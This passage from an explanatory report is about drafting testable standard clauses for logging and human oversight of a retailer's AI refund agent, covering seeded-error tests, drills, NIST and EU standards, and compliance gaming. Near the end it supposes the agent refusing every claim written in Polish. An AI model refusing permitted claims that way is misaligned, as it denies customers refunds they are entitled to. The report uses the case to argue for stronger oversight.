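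### What "shall", "should" and "may" mean

In a technical standard, the verb determines whether a sentence is binding. The ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021) define a requirement as "objectively verifiable criteria" that a company must meet in full to claim conformity. The IETF uses similar words but gives them their special meaning only when they are written in capitals.

| Word | In ISO and IEC standards | In IETF documents, in capitals |
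|---|---|---|
| Shall | A requirement | An absolute requirement |
| Should | A recommendation, which leaves other choices open | A developer may depart from it for a good reason, after weighing the consequences |
| May | A permission | Optional |
| Must | A constraint from outside the document, such as a law of nature or a legal duty | The same as "shall" |

The last row can cause mistakes because "The agent MUST log every refund" is a requirement in an Internet-Draft, but in an ISO standard it would only refer to a duty that another source imposes. Capitals matter too. In an example from OASIS, a standards consortium that uses the IETF's keywords, a lower-case "must" expresses only an intended effect.

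In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and the difference can decide a dispute. Because the sample of ISO/IEC 24970 recommends timestamps but doesn't require them, a company could leave them out and still claim to conform. However, Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), of the German occupational safety body KAN, warn that judges and business partners may expect a company to have followed even the parts of a standard that are not requirements. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and to consider leaving the content out if it isn't.

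ISO and IEC also prohibit subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and allow only verifiable requirements. "Appropriate logs" would fail this rule. A law can use such a phrase and leave the details to a standard, but repeating the phrase in the standard adds no detail.

### Who, when, what and the evidence

A testable clause specifies who must do what, under what condition, and what evidence would show that they did it. The passive "shall be ensured" leaves out who must act. In the refund example, the agent's supplier, the retailer and the payment service could each argue that the duty belonged to one of the others.

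The action can be a field to record, a process to follow or a result to achieve:

| Kind of clause | Example | How to check it | How a company can comply and still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Each approval entry contains the supervisor's name | Read the log | A bug enters the name of a supervisor who never answered |
| Process | The retailer reviews its triggers every quarter | Read the minutes | The review takes five minutes and changes nothing |
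| Result | An outsider can find out from the log who approved a refund | Give an outsider some past cases | The retailer picks the easy cases |

ISO and IEC prefer requirements that specify results rather than design. For example, a standard for tables should specify stability and strength instead of four wooden legs. This leaves designers free to find better solutions, but ISO and IEC also warn that such requirements can lead to complicated, costly and lengthy tests. Their rules usually exclude requirements about how a manufacturer makes a product, with exceptions such as pressure vessels, where the manufacturing itself may need inspection.

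Logging needs all three kinds of requirement. If a log lacks the model's version, nobody can add it reliably after an accident, so a standard should prescribe that field. New hazards emerge during use, so the standard should also require a review process. But a process is the easiest of the three to fake, and Knight Capital's certified processes did not prevent its losses.

### Eight specimen clauses for the refund agent

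The clauses below rewrite the vague sentence for the online retailer. They are examples with invented numbers, and no standards body has adopted them.

| | Subject | Specimen clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Events | The retailer shall log each refund request, escalation, answer, missed deadline, payment and refusal as a separate entry, with the order number, the time in UTC to the second, and the versions of the agent and its language model. |
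| 2 | Reconstruction | From the log and the files it refers to, a person who had no part in running the agent shall be able to establish within one hour what the agent did with a request, when, and on whose authority. |
| 3 | Integrity | At least once an hour, the retailer shall register the fingerprint of its latest log entry in an append-only register run by a company that it does not control. |
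| 4 | Retention | The retailer shall keep each entry, and the messages and photographs it refers to, for 24 months after the request closes, or until any dispute about it ends if that is later. |
| 5 | Trigger | The retailer shall set up its payment account to reject any refund that takes the total for an order above 1,000 dollars, unless a supervisor has approved that order, amount and card. |
| 6 | Time limit | The retailer shall provide enough supervisors to answer at least 95 percent of each month's escalations within 15 minutes. |
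| 7 | Default on silence | If no supervisor answers within 15 minutes, the agent shall pay nothing, tell the customer within five more minutes when to expect a reply, and pass the request to the next shift. |
| 8 | Reviewer competence | The retailer shall let a person approve refunds only if, in the past six months, that person has passed a seeded-error test that supports a detection rate of at least 80 percent at 95 percent confidence. |

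Clause 5 binds the retailer because the payment service is a separate company that may never have agreed to the standard. It applies to the total for an order so that a customer cannot avoid review by splitting a claim. Clause 6 also binds the retailer, rather than the shift supervisor, M. Okafor, because she doesn't decide how many people work her shift.

If the retailer has 9,000 escalations in a month, it can answer 450 of them late and still meet the time limit, even if all 450 fall on one evening. As with Waymo's fleet, a better clause would also set how many requests per hour the retailer must be able to handle.

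### Reconstructing a past case

To test clauses 1 and 2, an outside tester takes a sample of past requests, writes an account of each one from the log, and compares the accounts with the payment service's records and the customers' correspondence. The tester should draw the sample from the payment service's list and from customers' complaints, because the log may be missing payments or refusals.

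The sample should include a refund from just before a software update, a refund from just after it, a request that a supervisor refused, and a request that nobody answered in time. If an outsider can reconstruct only the ordinary cases, the test has not shown that the log would help in a dispute.

The same outsider can help test the log's integrity. A tester alters M. Okafor's approval in a copy of the log, recalculates the hash chain and gives the copy to the outsider. If the outsider accepts it, they probably haven't compared its fingerprints with those in the outside register.

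Retention is harder to test because a new agent has no 23-month-old entries. For a similar reason, ISO/IEC excludes requirements on a product's lifetime if no known test can verify them in a reasonably short time, and it doesn't accept the manufacturer's guarantee as a substitute. To test retention sooner, the tester could move the clock forward on a separate copy of the system and check that it deletes nothing too early. Once the agent has run for two years, requesting an old photograph is a better test, because it also shows whether anyone can still open the file.

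### A drill in which nobody answers

The drill for clause 7 needs a test order, the tester's own payment card, and a manager who silences the supervisors' notifications without warning them. The tester claims a $1,200 refund. After 20 minutes, the payment service should show no refund, the customer should have a message, the next shift should have the request, and the log should contain an entry for the missed deadline. A shift change is a good time for the drill because responsibility is most likely to be unclear then.

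Two variations would expose gaps in the specimen clause. In one, the next shift doesn't answer either, and the clause sets no further deadline. In the other, the supervisor approves the refund after 17 minutes, when the agent has already told the customer to wait, and the clause doesn't specify whether that approval still counts.

Another drill tests staffing. If M. Okafor needs 96 seconds for each request, she can answer nine within the 15-minute deadline. If sixty requests arrived together, the retailer would need seven supervisors to answer them all in time. It may reasonably decide not to pay for seven, but the drill would show how many customers would get the default instead of an answer.

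### Why 14 seeded errors

Seeded errors work like the planted claims suggested for testing Cigna's reviewers. For the refund agent, one might be a request with a photograph copied from another claim. Suppose a supervisor catches exactly 80 percent of such errors. If each catch is independent of the others, her chance of catching 14 out of 14 is:

0.8^14 ≈ 0.044

A less careful supervisor has an even smaller chance, so anyone at or below 80 percent will get a perfect score less than 5 percent of the time. This is what it means for a perfect score to support a rate of at least 80 percent at 95 percent confidence. Thirteen errors would not be enough, since 0.8^13 is about 0.055.

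| Detection rate to support | Errors needed if she catches all of them | Errors needed if she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The retailer has to choose the number of errors before the test. If it starts with 14 and adds eight more only after a miss, a supervisor who catches 80 percent of errors will pass about 7 percent of the time. Unlimited attempts are worse, since with five tries at the 14-error test she would pass at least once about 20 percent of the time, so the log should record every attempt.

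Good reviewers will also often fail the 14-error test. Someone who catches 90 percent of errors has only a 23 percent chance of a perfect score, so a failure is weak evidence that she is careless. A test with 30 errors and up to two permitted misses supports the same 80 percent catch rate, and she would pass it 41 percent of the time. A supervisor who catches 70 percent of errors, the rate assumed earlier for deciding when the agent should escalate, would pass the 14-error test less than 1 percent of the time. The retailer might need to reduce the number of requests it gives her before blaming her.

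Several other conditions affect what a pass is worth:

- The tester should spread the errors over the shift. Anthropic's testers became less careful during a session, so errors planted only in the first hour would flatter a tired reviewer.
- A supervisor who rejected everything would catch all 14 errors, so the test must also count the valid refunds she refuses.
- Fourteen errors divided among six supervisors measure the team and not any one of them.
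- The payment service has to block seeded refunds even if a supervisor approves them.

The same arithmetic applies to reconstruction. If an outsider correctly reconstructs all 59 randomly chosen cases, the result supports a success rate of at least 95 percent.

### Checklists or experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes tests ranging from checklists to observation. With a checklist, an auditor checks items based on Article 14 of the AI Act, such as whether the overseer has learned about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. With observation, researchers watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and correct the output accurately.

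A company can complete the checklist with little effort, but may pass it with oversight that doesn't work. Experiments require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and their results may not transfer. For example, a supervisor who can spot a false refund claim may not be able to spot an unfair job rejection. It is also unclear when a company should repeat the experiment, such as after a software update or a change of staff.

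Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. The doctors at Cigna were qualified and had the authority to overturn a denial, so they would have met two obvious items on such a list. For decisions that can seriously harm people, a small seeded-error test should be compulsory even when every checklist item is met. Langer and colleagues' position paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't measure how often checklists and experiments disagree.

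It also identifies a limit that a larger sample cannot remove, which is that a seeded error needs an agreed right answer. There is one for a refund claim with a copied photograph, or for a CV from which the software has misread a degree. There may not be one for whether a ranking of applicants is fair, because definitions of fairness conflict. A tester can still plant the clear errors, but catching them would not show whether the recruiter recognises unfairness.

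### How a clause gets legal force

The refund agent is probably outside the AI Act's high-risk category, so the eight clauses would most likely bind the retailer through a contract, perhaps with its payment company or insurer.

Europe relies mainly on harmonised standards for high-risk systems, while the United States relies largely on voluntary NIST documents, which other bodies can make compulsory.

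| Document | Latest stage | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, on quality management | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act |
| European standards on logging and oversight | Drafts | None yet |
| Audit controls in NIST's SP 800-53 | In use | Compulsory for US federal agencies; for others, only through a rule or contract |
| AI overlays for SP 800-53 | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026; project renamed in October | Voluntary |
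| NIST's agent identity project | Ten design tenets, October 2026 | Voluntary |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Launched in February 2026; listening sessions planned for April | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring | Published in March 2026 | None; it describes problems |

The European route is slow partly because national members can reject a text. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft of EN 18286 failed its public enquiry in January because too few countries voted in favour and their weighted population was too small. The committee received 1,288 comments and scheduled a five-day meeting in March to consider the disputed ones. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July. The logging and oversight drafts could face similar delays.

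SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, includes the list of audit record contents in AU-3. Many of its controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AU-11, for example, requires an organisation to keep audit records for a period it chooses. Once the retailer has written "24 months", a tester can check whether it keeps records that long but cannot use AU-11 to argue that 24 months is too short.

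An overlay adapts these controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five planned uses, including single agents and groups of agents. The project took this name on 20 October, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The most recent text it lists is a January outline for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's controls for moderate-impact systems, which a small retailer may not have. NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

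The AI Agent Standards Initiative began on 17 February. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its three priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks don't bind companies but often influence procurement and what supervisors expect. The Mondaq article therefore goes too far in arguing that agent risk is becoming a compliance obligation. A related request for information, with comments due by 9 March, covered escalation protocols, logging and the tracing of agents' actions.

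NIST's work on agent identity has progressed further. Its February concept paper included questions about auditing and non-repudiation (preventing someone from later denying an action), according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards* (2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October after more than 600 responses, sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal, temporary access. People should become involved when the stakes rise, and the agent should leave a tamper-evident trail that it cannot alter.

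These are sensible aims, but the summary gives no threshold for high stakes, so a tester could not yet fail anyone on that point. Requiring a trail that the agent cannot alter is also weaker than clause 3, which protects the log from the retailer too. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide, which could supply some of the missing detail.

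The lack of tests is a wider problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It reports a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods, and logs scattered across different parts of a system. The report collects practitioners' views and does not measure how common each problem is, but it suggests that a company trying to follow good practice in early 2026 would have had trouble finding agreement on what that was.

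### Who should choose the numbers

Critics object that standards committees decide questions about people's rights while appearing to settle technical details. The 80 percent in clause 8 shows how this can happen. In the family aid example, 240 of the 6,000 monthly proposals are wrong. If officials check every proposal and catch 80 percent of the errors, 48 families get the wrong amount, compared with 12 if they catch 95 percent. A committee that picks one of these rates decides how many families get the wrong amount so that reviews can be cheaper.

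Defenders can point out that the European Commission checks a harmonised standard against the law before citing it, that companies may comply in other ways, and that courts can still interpret the Act. The failed vote on EN 18286 also shows that national members don't approve whatever a committee sends them. But few people take part. The committee's 2025 survey drew 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC notes that ongoing projects are confidential. Miesner and Mattiuzzo warn that judges may also expect companies to follow mere recommendations. That would extend a committee's influence beyond its formal requirements.

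A better answer is for lawmakers or regulators to set the numbers that trade one group's interests against another's, and for committees to specify how to measure them. EU trading law already does some of this, since Commission regulations set both the five-second limit for alerts and the 100-microsecond clock tolerance. Regulators may be slow to change a number that turns out to be wrong, but people affected by it can at least find out who chose it.

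### Standards that people have to buy

The logging and oversight drafts are for sale, so a rejected job applicant would have to pay to read the rules that an employer's software is supposed to follow. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem on 5 March 2024, in Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission (C-588/21 P). Two non-profits had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused, partly to protect copyright. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required their disclosure.

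The judgment supports anyone who asks the Commission for EN 18286, but it concerned requests for access and did not abolish copyright in standards or order their free publication. The case for access to drafts is weaker because they have no legal effect yet, although the public could still change them at that stage.

Standards bodies reply that sales help pay for their work, and somebody would have to cover that cost if the standards were free. Public funding would be reasonable, because the European Commission requests these standards to make its own law workable. Charging is not inevitable, since NIST and the IETF publish their documents for free.

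### When passing the test becomes the goal

A company can also aim to pass its tests rather than prevent harm. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to meet it. Rao and colleagues report that one participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

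The retailer could meet clause 6 by telling supervisors to approve whatever is still waiting after 14 minutes. Seeded errors would expose this if some arrived at busy times, but the retailer could make them easy to spot. An outside tester should therefore write the errors, basing them on mistakes that supervisors have missed before. The tester should also choose the dates of the drills and keep them unannounced, which makes them harder to prepare for than an audit of documents.

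The tests would not take very long. Fourteen seeded requests at 96 seconds each would take about 22 minutes of a supervisor's time, though writing convincing ones might take the tester two days. Reconstructing 59 cases at up to an hour each could take a week and a half. A small retailer could instead reconstruct 14 cases and claim only an 80 percent success rate.

Measurable requirements don't cover every harm. If the refund agent began to refuse every claim written in Polish, the retailer could still pass all the tests above, because clauses 5 to 8 deal with payments that need approval and a refused claim never reaches a supervisor. A general legal duty to prevent such harm must therefore remain in force alongside the tests, and a pass should count as evidence of compliance but not as a complete defence. Clause 1 requires the agent to log its refusals, so an authority could still find the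 pattern by comparing them by language.
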